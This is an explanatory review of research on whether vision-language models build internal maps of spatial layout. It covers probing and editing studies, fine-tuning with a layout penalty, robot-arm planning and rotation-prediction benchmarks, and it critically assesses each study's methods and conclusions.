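The identity part depends only on the object's colour and shape, and the position part only on where the object is. Over many random scenes, the position parts of a red cube roughly cancel out, so the average of its vectors is close to its identity part. Subtracting that average from any one of the vectors leaves the position part and noise.

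Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers and that objects stood either on the left or on the right:

| | On the left | On the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (8.3, 5.6) | (7.7, 6.4) | (8, 6) |
| Blue sphere | (4.3, 2.6) | (3.7, 3.4) | (4, 3) |

The hidden states for the cube and the sphere are 5 units apart even when the objects are in the same place, while moving the cube from left to right changes its state by only 1 unit. Subtracting each object's average state removes the difference between the objects, leaving (0.3, −0.4) for either object on the left and (−0.3, 0.4) for either object on the right.

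Eight colours and three shapes give 24 averages, and Wang and Gao's actual procedure deletes all 23 directions in which these averages differ, out of several thousand. This gives the same result as subtraction in the example, but in a real model it also deletes any part of the position signal that shares a direction with colour or shape. The method may therefore underestimate how much the model encodes about the layout.

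### A faint layout in the middle layers

Position explained very little of the variation in the hidden states. At layer 17 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, colour accounted for 11.9% of the variation and position for 0.085%, about 140 times less. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) suggests that such a signal may have little effect partly because image vectors can be large enough to drown out positional information in attention.

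Wang and Gao ranked pairs of objects by how similar their hidden states were, and separately by how close together the objects were in the scene. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 before they removed the identity part of the hidden states and 0.61 afterwards. A probe then identified an object's colour correctly only 13% of the time, about chance for eight colours.

They also calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

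E = ½ Σ w(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖², where w(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2τ²)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between two objects in the scene, and τ sets the scale. Objects τ apart have a weight of 0.61 and objects 3τ apart have a weight of 0.01, so the energy is high mainly when nearby objects have very different hidden states. Wang and Gao divided this energy by the average energy after randomly reassigning the hidden states among the objects. The ratio was lowest in the middle layers, around layer 17 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 18 in InternVL3-8B.

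Every object rests on the floor, so a map of these scenes needs only two dimensions, although the paper's title suggests three. Objects that are close together on the floor also tend to be close together in the frames. The patch positions that the model receives as input, averaged over the camera's path, could therefore produce a similar pattern without any representation of depth. The improvement in the middle layers is some evidence against this, because the patch positions are available from the start. But the correlation of 0.61 is hard to interpret without knowing the correlation that average image positions would give on their own.

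### What happens when objects exchange colours

Wang and Gao also tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers from positions or from appearances. For each of 50 scenes, they rendered one version with the objects' colours swapped and another with their positions swapped, then asked the same questions about every version. On questions about which of two objects was closer to a third, swapping colours changed 41.0% of the answers, and swapping positions changed 48.6%. They conclude that the model relies heavily on colour rather than on a robust map.

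This doesn't follow, because the colours were swapped without changing the wording of the questions. Suppose four cubes of the same size stand in a row, with green at −2, magenta at 0, purple at 1 and cyan at 3. If the question is whether the purple or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta one, the correct answer is purple. Then the magenta and cyan cubes swap colours, and so do the purple and green ones. Magenta is now at 3, cyan at 0 and purple at −2, so the correct answer becomes cyan.

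For cubes of the same size, swapping colours is the same as swapping positions, so a model with a perfect map of the scene would also change its answer. If the shapes differ, the question may name an object that no longer exists. In a fair version of the test, each question would name the same objects by their new colours.

The yes-or-no questions, such as whether one object is to the left of another, are better evidence of a fault. Scrambling the layout should reverse about half of the answers, but it changed only 7.3%, and swapping colours changed 3.5%. Any map the model held therefore had little effect on these answers.

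### Training the models to sharpen the layout

If the answers depend on the map, making it clearer should improve them. Wang and Gao fine-tuned both models for 500 steps on about 3,000 questions about synthetic scenes, adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = language loss + λ × energy

They rescaled the energy so that a model could not reduce it just by shrinking its hidden states, and they updated only the attention weights in the middle layers.

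They also prove that if the hidden states have to stay spread out, the penalty favours the arrangement with the lowest energy, which follows smooth patterns across the scene. For many objects spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, the first three patterns approach cos πx, cos πy and cos πz. Each falls steadily from 1 to −1 along its axis, so it preserves the order of the objects in that direction.

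The table gives accuracy in per cent on VSI-Bench and MindCube, neither of which uses these synthetic scenes.

| | Plain fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VSI-Bench | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MindCube | 41.3 | 48.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, VSI-Bench | 36.7 | 42.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, MindCube | 45.2 | 51.7 |

The headline gain of 12.1 points is Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rise in accuracy from 47.9% to 60.0% on VSI-Bench's easy questions about relative direction. A penalty based on distances in the flat image brought no improvement, which suggests the geometry of the scene mattered.

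However, Wang and Gao compare their models only with other fine-tuned versions and don't report the original models' scores, so some of the gain may come from limiting the damage caused by fine-tuning. On VSI-Bench's counting questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 7.4% after plain fine-tuning and 7.2% with the penalty, far less than it would have scored by always answering 2. The paper is also inconsistent about λ, listing 35.6% for λ = 3 and 29.5% for λ = 0.3, while its appendix says the main Qwen2.5-VL-7B results used 0.3.

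### Does the answer depend on the encoded position?

A model may not use even an accurate map to answer, since a probe can find information that no later layer uses. To try to rule this out, Wang and Gao shifted an object's hidden states at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either in the direction that a probe associated with a larger x coordinate or in the opposite direction. The probe's estimate moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 when they shifted the states by the same amount in a direction the probe couldn't detect.

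They write that the map "causally controls the model's spatial outputs", but this experiment measured only the probe's estimate. They built the push from the probe's own weights, so it was almost certain to move that estimate. They did not report whether the model's answers changed.

Kang and colleagues measured how position vectors affect a model's answers. They took these vectors, which they call spatial IDs, from the hidden states of the object's name in the question, such as the word "mug", rather than from its image patches. In their account, attention copies the object's position from the image to its name, and later layers use that position for reasoning. Adding spatial IDs chosen to reverse the model's answer reversed it about twice as often as adding random vectors did.

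The IDs represent places in the flat image, so they don't necessarily include depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving an object's ID up or down changed the model's preference between "front" and "behind" as well as between "above" and "below". The model therefore seems to have inferred depth partly from height in the image.

Kang and colleagues also found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answered questions about left and right wrongly, the objects' spatial IDs tended to be wrong too. This is only a correlation, but it avoids the problem of unnatural edits because the models produced these hidden states without intervention.

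### When an edit reaches the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, applied similar edits to ten open VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They asked which quarter of a photograph contained an object, with options A to D. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of object names separately for each quarter, then edited the name in a new question:

h ← h + 5 × (average for the new quarter − average for the true quarter)

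They measured how often the model's preferred letter changed to the new quarter's, and subtracted the rate for random vectors of the same length.

When the prompt asked for only a letter, edits up to layer 8 had almost no effect. The effect peaked between layers 12 and 32, at 8 to 33 percentage points depending on the model. Wang and Xu infer that the models encode position in early layers and use it in later ones. But they did not separately measure how well the early layers encode position, so the position information may not have reached the object's name by then. The depth at which edits take effect also varies with the test. On a second set of photographs, edits at layer 4 already had an effect of about 8 points in four models.

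In some models, the position signal seems to move along the prompt. In InternVL3-8B, on the second set, editing the object's name had its largest effect, 11 points, at layer 12. Editing the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, had its largest effect, 46 points, at layer 20.

The effect of editing the name depended heavily on the prompt. With "Let's think step by step", it peaked at less than 1 point in eight of the ten models. Prompts that told the model to look at the object and describe or note its position restored an effect in all ten. Wang and Xu conclude that reasoning in words suppresses this route to the answer, while attention to the image preserves it.

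The timing of the measurement may explain much of this. Wang and Xu measured the preference among the four letters at the next token. After "Let's think step by step", that token would normally begin an explanation, whereas both visual prompts end by asking for only the letter. When they instead measured the preference just before the model gave its letter, the effect at layer 16 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B was 12.5 points, compared with 0.2 at the first token. In the other two models they checked, the effect was close to zero, although the edit still raised the new letter's score.

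Position still affects the models' complete answers when they reason step by step. With a prompt asking for such reasoning, the edits lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models. When the prompt asked for only a letter, accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points in nine of the ten models. The exception was Janus-Pro-7B, which scored 50% with and without the edit, although it had shown the largest immediate effect, 33 points.

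The factor of 5 moves a hidden state five times as far as the average gap between two quarters, so these edits may create the kind of unnatural state that Grant and colleagues warned about. With a factor of 1, the effect on the preferred letter was at most 5.3 points. But small edits may also fail because they miss other copies of the position.

### Position information outside the object

There is good evidence that VLMs spread position information widely. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs on pictures of three objects in a row or column. In the main experiments, linear probes read each object's position almost perfectly from its own patches. But when the researchers swapped the position information in two objects' patches, while keeping their colours, the model's answer did not reliably change.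 It did change when they also swapped the strips of background around the objects.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) also found in *Where To Look?* that the image tokens with the strongest effect on an answer often lie outside the object in question. Wang and Gao's map comes only from the patches that each object covers, so even a perfect layout in those patches could be a copy that has little influence on the answer.

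Other information that probes can read does affect the model's answers. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about colours and shapes in diagrams fell when the hidden states that probes read best were replaced with an average. This replacement also removes everything else in those hidden states, so it can't isolate the effect of the property that the probe was reading.

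Cui and colleagues strengthened the position signal in every image token of ordinary photographs. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. With simpler photographs, the method also corrected 53% to 68% of errors about relations such as "on" and "under" or "in front" and "behind", so the signal may help with depth too. A direction learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of errors about vertical ones, almost as many as the 35% for a direction learned from vertical arrangements, so the signal isn't specific to one axis.

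## Tracing position, orientation and shape through the model

Wang and Gao searched for one property, position, in the image patches that each object covers. SpatialProbe, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, extends the search to three properties and four places in 18 open VLMs with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each property, the researchers ask whether a probe can read it from the hidden states, whether the model updates it when the prompt describes an action, and whether the model's answer depends on it. They call these steps construction, operation and use.

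"Construction" corresponds to structured representation, and "operation" corresponds to transformation prediction. "Use" applies the causal standard to both, so it doesn't test planning. To test planning, Yang and colleagues gave the models a simulated robot arm.

The models did best on position, worse on orientation and worst on shape. There is good evidence that they fail to rotate an object from a description, but it is less clear that they fail to encode its shape.

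### One question at four places

Suppose a picture shows a mug and a laptop on a table, with the mug's handle pointing right. The question is which way the handle points from the camera's perspective, and the options are left, right, towards the camera and away from it. Yang and colleagues would read the hidden states at four places between the picture and the answer:

| Place | What it is for the mug question |
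|---|---|
| Image embeddings | the patches that the handle covers, as they leave the projector |
| Object's image tokens | the same patches at a layer inside the language model |
| Name token | the word "handle" in the question |
| Answer token | the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer |

When the handle covers several patches, the researchers average them. They try 12 layers of the language model and use the one where probes work best on the training questions. The probes are linear, and the researchers train them on objects that never appear in the test questions.

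The mug question is about orientation. Position questions ask about left and right, near and far, or above and below. Shape questions ask whether two polycubes, solids built from equal cubes, fit together without turning either one. All the scenes come from a simulator, which supplies the exact outline and direction of every object.

Because the questions have different numbers of options, the researchers rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 100, much as Andon Labs does for floor plans. A probe that read the handle's direction correctly 70% of the time, with four options, would therefore score 60. These are the averages over the 18 models:

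| | Position | Orientation | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, image embeddings | 87.7 | 48.6 | 19.4 |
| Probe, object's image tokens | 93.9 | 58.1 | 19.6 |
| Probe, name token | 86.1 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
| Probe, answer token | 84.5 | 54.0 | 4.3 |
| The models' own answers | 51 | 15 | 0 |

### Why the probes beat the answers

On a two-option question, a score of 84.5 means the probe was right 92% of the time, and a score of 51 means the model was right about 76% of the time. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples from the same simulator, while the models were given none. Some of the gap may therefore come from this training, and fine-tuning the models on the same examples would show how much.

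Practice probably isn't the whole explanation. On left/right questions, the models' answers were as accurate as the probes, so the models could handle the format. On above/below questions about two cubes, the models were right 90.0% of the time when the upper cube also appeared higher in the picture, but 34.8% of the time when it didn't. The probes were 81% to 96% accurate in both cases. The models seem to have answered based on height in the picture even when their hidden states contained the real relation.

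Probes recovered the orientation of whole objects much better than that of their parts. They scored 67 to 82 on the direction an object faces, but only 30 to 39 on the direction of a part such as a mug's handle. They also separated objects facing towards the camera from those facing away much more clearly than objects facing left from those facing right. This makes sense if the probes rely on appearance, since the front and back of a laptop look different, while its left and right views are close to mirror images.

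Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) recovered orientation far more precisely in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They used linear functions of the image embeddings to predict how far a picture or object had turned in the image plane, with an average error below 3 degrees, but the models themselves failed when asked for the angle.

However, for the two newer models in that study, each image set contained 180 versions of one picture, rotated in one-degree steps. With 144 used for training and 36 for testing, most test images had a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The function could therefore score well by interpolating between neighbours, even if it did not work on other pictures. SpatialProbe's lower scores are more informative about orientation in general, because its probes were tested on new objects turned in three dimensions.

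### Is shape missing?

Yang and colleagues conclude that shape is lost at the first step, construction. This is convincing at the answer token, where a model that had computed whether the two blocks fit would need the result. The probes found almost nothing there, and the answers were at chance.

The results from the image are harder to interpret, because fit depends on a combination of two shapes. For these questions, the researchers join the vectors of the two blocks, and a linear probe can only add a score for one block to a score for the other. Suppose that one block has a peg on the left or right, the other has a hole on the left or right, and they fit when the sides match. Let p be the score for the peg's side and q the score for the hole's side, including any constant. The probe answers "fits" when p + q is above zero, so it would need:

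p(left) + q(left) > 0 and p(right) + q(right) > 0

p(left) + q(right) < 0 and p(right) + q(left) < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four scores sum to more than zero, but adding those in the second shows that the sum is less than zero. The inequalities cannot all hold, so a linear probe must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, even if the model encodes both blocks perfectly.

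The researchers repeated the test with small neural networks as probes, which can learn such combinations, and these did no better. But they received the same averaged patches, and averaging can destroy information about how the parts of a shape are arranged, as the BedBench probe results suggested. The models in SpatialProbe clearly didn't determine whether the blocks fit, but they may encode more about each block than the probes could find.

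The information the probes found had little to do with shape. When blocks didn't fit, the probe on the object's image tokens correctly predicted that they wouldn't 70.8% of the time if one block was only turned the wrong way, but just 45.3% of the time if the shapes didn't match.

### Turning the mug in words

In the forward test, the prompt adds that someone turns the mug a quarter turn anticlockwise. To meet the equivariance condition, the updated hidden states must encode "away". Yang and colleagues train the probe on prompts about a bystander object, here the laptop, so that the probe can't learn the effect of the turn from the words.

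They then test each scene with a pair of prompts. The probe must output "away" after the mug's quarter turn, but still output "right" after an action that doesn't change the answer, such as sliding the mug across the table. This rules out a probe whose output changes whenever anything happens to the mug.

The forward score is how often the probe gives both readings, minus how often it gives them when the laptop replaces the mug in both descriptions. If the two rates were 40% and 12%, the score would be 28 points. The actual scores were:

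| | Described movement | Described rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Object's image tokens | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Name token | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| Answer token | 27.6 | 4.7 |

Describing a movement therefore updates the model's representation of an object's position, for example from "left of the laptop" to "right of the laptop". But even at the answer token, the update appeared in only about a quarter of the scenes after subtracting the control rate. It also barely appeared in the object's image tokens, although the researchers placed the description before the picture so that it could influence those tokens.

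This looks more like working out a new relation in the text than moving an object within a scene. A model could often succeed by linking "moves the mug to the right" with the answer "right". The bystander control shows that the update is specific to the object that moves, but it doesn't rule out this verbal rule. A stricter test would compare moving the mug 10 cm to the right, which leaves it to the left of the laptop, with moving it 40 cm, which takes it past the laptop.

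Rotation produced almost no update. At the name token, a described rotation shifted the hidden states in nearly the same direction as a movement that left the answer unchanged, with a cosine of 0.998 (1 would mean identical directions). Yang and colleagues infer that the model marks the mug as acted on without representing the turn. If this shift is an average over many questions, updates to different new orientations would cancel out, so the near-zero forward scores are better evidence than the cosine.

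The researchers also checked whether the models failed because they had misread the starting direction. They added a sentence such as "Initially, the handle points right" and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by 50.7 points on half turns and fell by 3.3 points on quarter turns. On quarter turns, 48.6% of answers named the direction opposite the starting one.

In the mug example, many models would answer "left" after a quarter turn when told that the handle starts out pointing right. They seem to treat a rotation as a flip, which gives the correct answer for half turns. Nearly half of the quarter-turn answers followed this pattern, so it is a strong tendency but not a fixed rule. This is the clearest result in SpatialProbe because it comes from the models' answers and doesn't depend on a probe.

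However, the models had to answer with a single letter. A model that could write first might work out that the handle turns from pointing right to pointing away, as in the cube-rolling puzzle. But reasoning in words doesn't reliably help with pictures. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that prompting them to reason step by step consistently lowered their performance. The flip test may be an exception, because the added sentence already gives the starting direction in words. Repeating the test with written reasoning would show whether the models lack the rule for a quarter turn or just can't apply it in one step.

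### Working out the turn from two pictures

In the inverse test, a probe is used to predict the axis, direction or angle of the turn after the model has processed both pictures. The score is how much better this probe performs than one that has only the more informative picture.

A probe on the image embeddings predicted which way an object had moved, with a score of 43.3 points. But the encoder processes the two pictures separately, and the researchers joined the embeddings before giving them to the probe, so the probe could have compared the two positions itself. The results for distance are better evidence that the model makes the comparison. The score for how far the object had moved was −1.1 points at the image embeddings and between 26.6 and 34.3 inside the language model, where the tokens of the second picture can use information from the first.

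For rotations, the scores for axis and direction never exceeded 6.6 points. The angle was readable at the name token for 30-degree turns, scoring 39.3 points, but scored at most 3.5 for larger turns. The two pictures look alike after a small turn, so the models may be registering that similarity instead of the angle.

*Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* raises the same doubt about LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of SpatialProbe's 18 models. This model takes only one image per question, so it was not given the inverse test. When it was asked to judge whether two objects were the same or mirror images, its middle layers contained a direction related to the rotation angle. However, a model can encode the angle between two visible objects and still be unable to predict a view it hasn't seen.

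### Editing the handle's direction

The use tests are causal edits. For the mug, suppose that both the probe and the model give "right". The researchers push the hidden state towards the average for another direction, say "towards the camera":

h′ = h + α Π(t − h)

Here h is the original hidden state and t is the average for "towards the camera". Π keeps only the part of the change that distinguishes the four directions, and α sets its strength.

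The sufficiency score is how much more often the model answers "towards the camera" after the edit than after a random edit of the same size. For the necessity score, setting t to the average over all four directions and α to 1 removes the information about where the handle points. The score is how much more accuracy drops after this edit than after a random one.

The sufficiency score at the image embeddings was 36.9 points for above/below, 14.8 for the direction an object faces, and less than 2 for the direction of a part, such as the handle. Edits at the name token instead shifted left/right answers by 14.8 points and near/far answers by 24.4. These edits use an α above 1, so they may create unnatural states and overstate the effect of normal variation.

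Necessity scores were much smaller, at most 6.4 points for edits to the image side. The models may still use the information, because these edits leave other copies in place, such as those Cui and colleagues found in the background around an object.

The sufficiency score for the direction an object faces fell from 14.8 to 4.9 points after a described action, and it fell in all 18 models. Yang and colleagues conclude that the answers no longer use orientation. But the score counts only answers that name the direction the researchers edited in. Also, the encoder never received the turn, so the image embeddings can't include its effect.

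Suppose the edit makes the handle point towards the camera before a quarter turn anticlockwise. A model that used the edited direction and applied the turn correctly would answer "right", and one that reversed that direction instead would answer "away". Both answers depend on the edited orientation, but the score would count both as failures. Checking whether the answer differs from the edited direction by the stated angle would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the edited orientation.

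The prompt could also change these scores, as it did for Wang and Xu. SpatialProbe's edits show what influences a one-letter answer, but the influences may be different when a model writes before answering.

### Planning with a robot arm

The planning set has 234 tasks in a physics simulation. In 114 of them, the robot arm has to place one object beside another, point a part of the object in a given direction, or both, such as putting a mug next to a laptop with the handle pointing at the laptop. These tasks follow *PartInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of robot tasks whose instructions refer to parts of objects. In the other 120, the task is to use the arm to join two polycubes into a solid block, turning one if necessary, or to report that they can't fit.

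The VLM can pick an object up, move it by 5 to 40 cm, rotate it about one of three axes, and put it down. Separate software plans the arm's movements. In the Stepwise set-up, the VLM receives a new picture each turn and chooses one action. In the other set-up, CaP-Agent0, it writes nine candidate programs, merges them into one and receives the result before it continues. CaP-Agent0 comes from *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing models that control robots by writing code.

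All the models attempted the same 48 tasks in both set-ups:

| | Success |
|---|---|
| 18 open models, average, Stepwise | 9.4% |
| 18 open models, average, CaP-Agent0 | 4.7% |
| Best open-model result (Qwen3.5-27B) | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, both set-ups | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both set-ups | 54.2% |

Eight of the 48 tasks involve blocks that can't fit. A model that declared every pair of blocks impossible would solve all eight, or 16.7%, without any spatial reasoning. The open models average less than this, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 25.0% is only four tasks higher. Some models used this shortcut, and Yang and colleagues mark those that ended at least 90% of their block tasks this way. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.2%, equivalent to 26 tasks, which is far too many for the shortcut to explain.

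To find out why the open models failed, the researchers identified the first mistake that each failed attempt never recovered from. This was a wrong movement in 29.2% of failures, a wrong rotation in 28.5%, a wrong judgement in 28.5% and a collision in 9.6%. Wrong judgements include stopping before reaching the goal and misjudging whether two blocks fit. In one failure, Qwen3-VL-32B had to turn a bottle about the front-back axis but turned it about the vertical axis, which leaves an upright bottle upright.

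Movements and rotations caused almost the same share of failures, so these figures don't show that rotation is harder. The models' choices are better evidence, since 17 of the 18 chose a correct movement more often than a correct rotation. Similarly, in the forward test, 16 of the 18 updated their hidden states more often after a described movement than after a described rotation. But a random movement may be more likely than a random rotation to bring an object closer to its goal, so comparing their choices requires a chance rate for each kind of action.

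Yang and colleagues probed the hidden states during the Stepwise attempts. Just before a decisive rotation error, a probe decoded the current direction of the relevant part correctly 42.3% of the time, compared with 32.6% before matched correct rotations. The errors therefore don't seem to come from an unusually poor reading of the scene. After the model wrote its action, the probe decoded the resulting direction no better than a prediction from the action's text or the starting direction alone.

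Given the forward test, we would expect this if the models choose rotations without representing the results, but it doesn't prove that this failure caused the errors. The starting direction was readable in less than half of the cases, so the models may often have failed to represent that too. Giving them the starting direction in words, as in the flip test, would show how many errors remain.

### What GPT-6 Astra's score leaves open

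GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many tasks as the best open model, so a pattern found in models of up to 32 billion parameters may not hold for the strongest ones. With 48 tasks, the 95% interval for its score is about 40% to 68%, well above the open models' average. But OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights, so outside researchers can't run the tests of construction, operation or use on it.

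GPT-6 Astra may represent rotations internally in a way that the open models don't. It may also calculate them in words, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model, which can write down coordinates and apply a rule. In CaP-Agent0, the model can do the same calculation in code. Even its written reasoning might not show which method it uses, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can solve problems with fewer written steps.

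Another possibility is that the model corrects mistakes after seeing them. In both set-ups, it receives new pictures as it works, so it can turn the mug the wrong way, notice this and turn it back if any turns remain. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled the model's success on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tabletop robot tasks, because it could detect failed actions and try again. It had also prepared notes and code from demonstrations, which SpatialProbe didn't provide. In the same experiments, it often struggled to tell whether an action had physically succeeded.

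Models can fail to orient an object correctly even when they see the result of each turn. In *RoTA-Bench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rotate an unfamiliar 3D object until its silhouette matched a target, and showed them a new picture after every turn. Twenty undergraduates succeeded in all 400 of their attempts. The best of the nine VLMs tested, which included GPT-6 Astra, was GPT-5.6 Sol, with a success rate of 17%. A simple program with access to the true orientation error solved every task by always choosing the turn that reduced the error most. The main difficulty was therefore judging orientation from pictures rather than planning a long sequence of turns.

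RoTA-Bench requires a close match, with turns as small as one degree, whereas many of SpatialProbe's goals need only the right general direction. GPT-6 Astra may be able to choose between "left" and "away" for a mug's handle without being able to track an unfamiliar object precisely. To test whether it predicts the result of a turn, researchers could ask it before each rotation where the handle will point, and withhold the next picture until it answers. Correct predictions for unfamiliar objects, angles and axes would show that it can predict rotations, but not whether it does so in words or through an internal representation of the object.

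## Predicting a change that is described but not shown

To test whether a model can predict the result of a change, researchers show it a picture of the scene beforehand and describe the change in words. They withhold the second picture so that the model can't simply compare the two. RotOutBench uses this test with short strings of characters turned upside down, and SpaceCast-Bench uses it with furniture in real rooms.

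Models score poorly on both benchmarks, apparently for different reasons. The small models tested on RotOutBench seem not to have learned what each character turns into. The stronger models tested on SpaceCast-Bench seem to lose most of their points because they can't infer the layout of a room from photographs.

### Reading a string upside down

RotOutBench comes from the paper *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026). Wang and colleagues tested nine small open VLMs on 342 strings of one to five characters, using only b, q, d, p, 6 and 9. Rotating these characters by 180 degrees swaps b with q, d with p, and 6 with 9.

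A model reads a picture of the string, then the same picture rotated 180 degrees. In a separate trial, it sees only the original picture and has to say what it would read after the rotation. This last question is new. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) had instead asked models how far a picture they were shown had been rotated.

Take the string 6b. The 6 becomes a 9 and the b becomes a q. The rotation also moves the right-hand character to the left, so the answer is q9. In general,

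rot(c₁c₂…cₙ) = ρ(cₙ)…ρ(c₂)ρ(c₁)

where ρ gives the character that each one turns into. For 9dp6b, reversing the order gives b6pd9, and replacing each character then gives q9dp6.

Six of the nine models read both versions correctly more than 90% of the time. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| | Reads original | Reads rotated version | Predicts rotated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
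| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8 | 99.1 | 2.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.0 |

The best result, 6.14%, is 21 strings out of 342. Even these low scores may overstate the models' ability, because some strings, including 69, 96, bq, qb, dp and pd, look the same upside down. RotOutBench contains every two-character combination, so a model that copied the original string would get at least these six right, or 1.75%. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5 clearly did better than that.

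The high reading scores show that the rotated strings were legible, but they don't show that the models have any ability to reason about rotation. A picture of 6b turned upside down is also a picture of q9, so a model can read it without recognising it as a rotated 6b.

Wang and colleagues also collected 68 drawings and icons whose meaning changes when they are upside down. The models described the rotated version correctly 41% to 59% of the time when they saw it, and predicted it 9% to 26% of the time when they didn't. The models also had to pick the rotated version of a picture from four candidates, and scored 18% to 26%, no better than guessing. Since all the pictures were in view, an inability to imagine the result can't be the only cause of this failure.

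### Imagery or a missing rule

To check whether the images were the problem, the researchers gave six of the models the strings as typed text. This made little difference. Four of them read every string correctly, but none correctly predicted more than 3.22% of the rotated strings.

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that the failure isn't only a matter of processing images. But the text version of the task isn't purely verbal, because typed text identifies a letter without giving its shape. A model that receives the letter b must have learned what a b looks like or memorized that it turns into a q.

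The published examples of wrong answers suggest that models have more trouble turning the characters than reversing their order. When the prompt made clear that 6b was the original string, four of the nine models answered b6, which has the right order but leaves both characters unturned. Three copied 6b, one answered b9 and one answered 9q. Some models also answered q when asked what a single q would become, even though that question involves no reordering. These examples were selected because they were failures, so they can't show how common each kind of mistake was.

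One prompt told the models that the order reverses and that each character turns into its rotated counterpart, but did not list the counterparts. No model scored above 3.22% with this prompt. Adding the three pairs to it would help show why. If accuracy then rose sharply, the models had lacked the pairs. If it didn't, they probably can't carry out both steps when answering with only the string, as every prompt asked them to do.

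The models may fail both because they don't know the pairs and because they lack visual imagery. A person who has never noticed that an upside-down b is a q can work it out by imagining the rotation. These models were shown the b and could neither recall the answer nor work it out, which is some evidence that they can't rotate a shape internally.

The researchers then looked inside Qwen3.5-VL-9B. They took the hidden state from which the model starts its answer to the prediction question, and compared it with the states from three other conditions:

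- reading the rotated picture
- reading the rotated picture with a prompt that says it has already been rotated
- predicting the rotation from typed text

The prediction state was closest to the second of these conditions. Wang and colleagues infer that the model partly approaches the state it would have if it saw the rotated string. But this is also the only one of the three conditions that, like the prediction question, includes both a picture and wording about rotation, so the states might be similar whatever string the picture contained. The study did not include a condition with the original picture and the same wording. The inference would be much stronger if the prediction state were closer to the state for the rotated picture than to the state for the original.

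They also applied the model's final output step to each layer's hidden state, to see which answer it favoured:

margin = score of rotated string − score of original string

In the late layers, the average margin was negative, so the original string was ahead. This agrees with the low scores, but for 6b the margin compares only q9 with 6b and leaves out b6, the answer several models gave. Little here contradicts SpatialProbe, in which a described rotation barely changed the hidden states.

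All nine models are small, and none had the chance to reason at length before answering. A larger model that wrote out the pairs and then reversed the string might solve RotOutBench easily, much as reasoning models easily rolled a cube in words. The results show a clear failure in these models but are weak evidence of how the strongest ones would perform.

### Changing a real room

SpaceCast-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, tests stronger models on a more practical problem. It has 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes that earlier projects had scanned in 3D. The scans record each room's geometry, so a program can move or rotate the objects and calculate the correct answer. The models see only photographs from before the change.

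Most questions involve objects that never appear in the same photograph. The model receives one photograph of each group of objects, and usually a few more that link the two places. Removing the linking photographs lowered average accuracy on compass directions across six models from 39.9% to 34.6%, so the models combine views to some extent.

The questions come at three levels. To illustrate each, suppose a pillow lies on a bed and a lamp stands 1 metre east and 1 metre north of the pillow.

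At the first level, *static perception*, nothing changes. The prompt gives the direction the camera faces, and the model must name the compass direction of the lamp from the pillow, which is northeast.

At the second level, *local change*, someone moves, orbits or removes one object. If the bed moves 2 metres north, the pillow goes with it, and the lamp is now southeast of the pillow. To answer correctly, the model has to infer that the pillow moves, because the question mentions only the bed's move. In one published failure, models moved a table but left behind the computer mouse on top of it.

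In the third level, *rotation of the whole scene*, all the furniture rotates 90 degrees clockwise around the camera, as seen from above, while the camera stays fixed. The lamp again ends up southeast of the pillow.

Other questions cover distance, whether one object hides another, and directions as seen from the camera or from an object in the room. A model that repeated the original relation would get most questions at the second and third levels wrong, because the change alters the correct answer in 2,217 of the 2,494.

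Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, with 58.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 56.7% and Qwen3.7-Plus with 55.3%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 39.3%. Twelve volunteers averaged 87.2%, and random guessing scored 25.9%.

In SpaceCast-Bench, objects go straight to their new places without falling or bumping into anything. *CausalSpatial* tests some of what this leaves out, such as whether moving an object will cause a collision. It found a similar gap, with people scoring 84% and GPT-5 scoring 54%.

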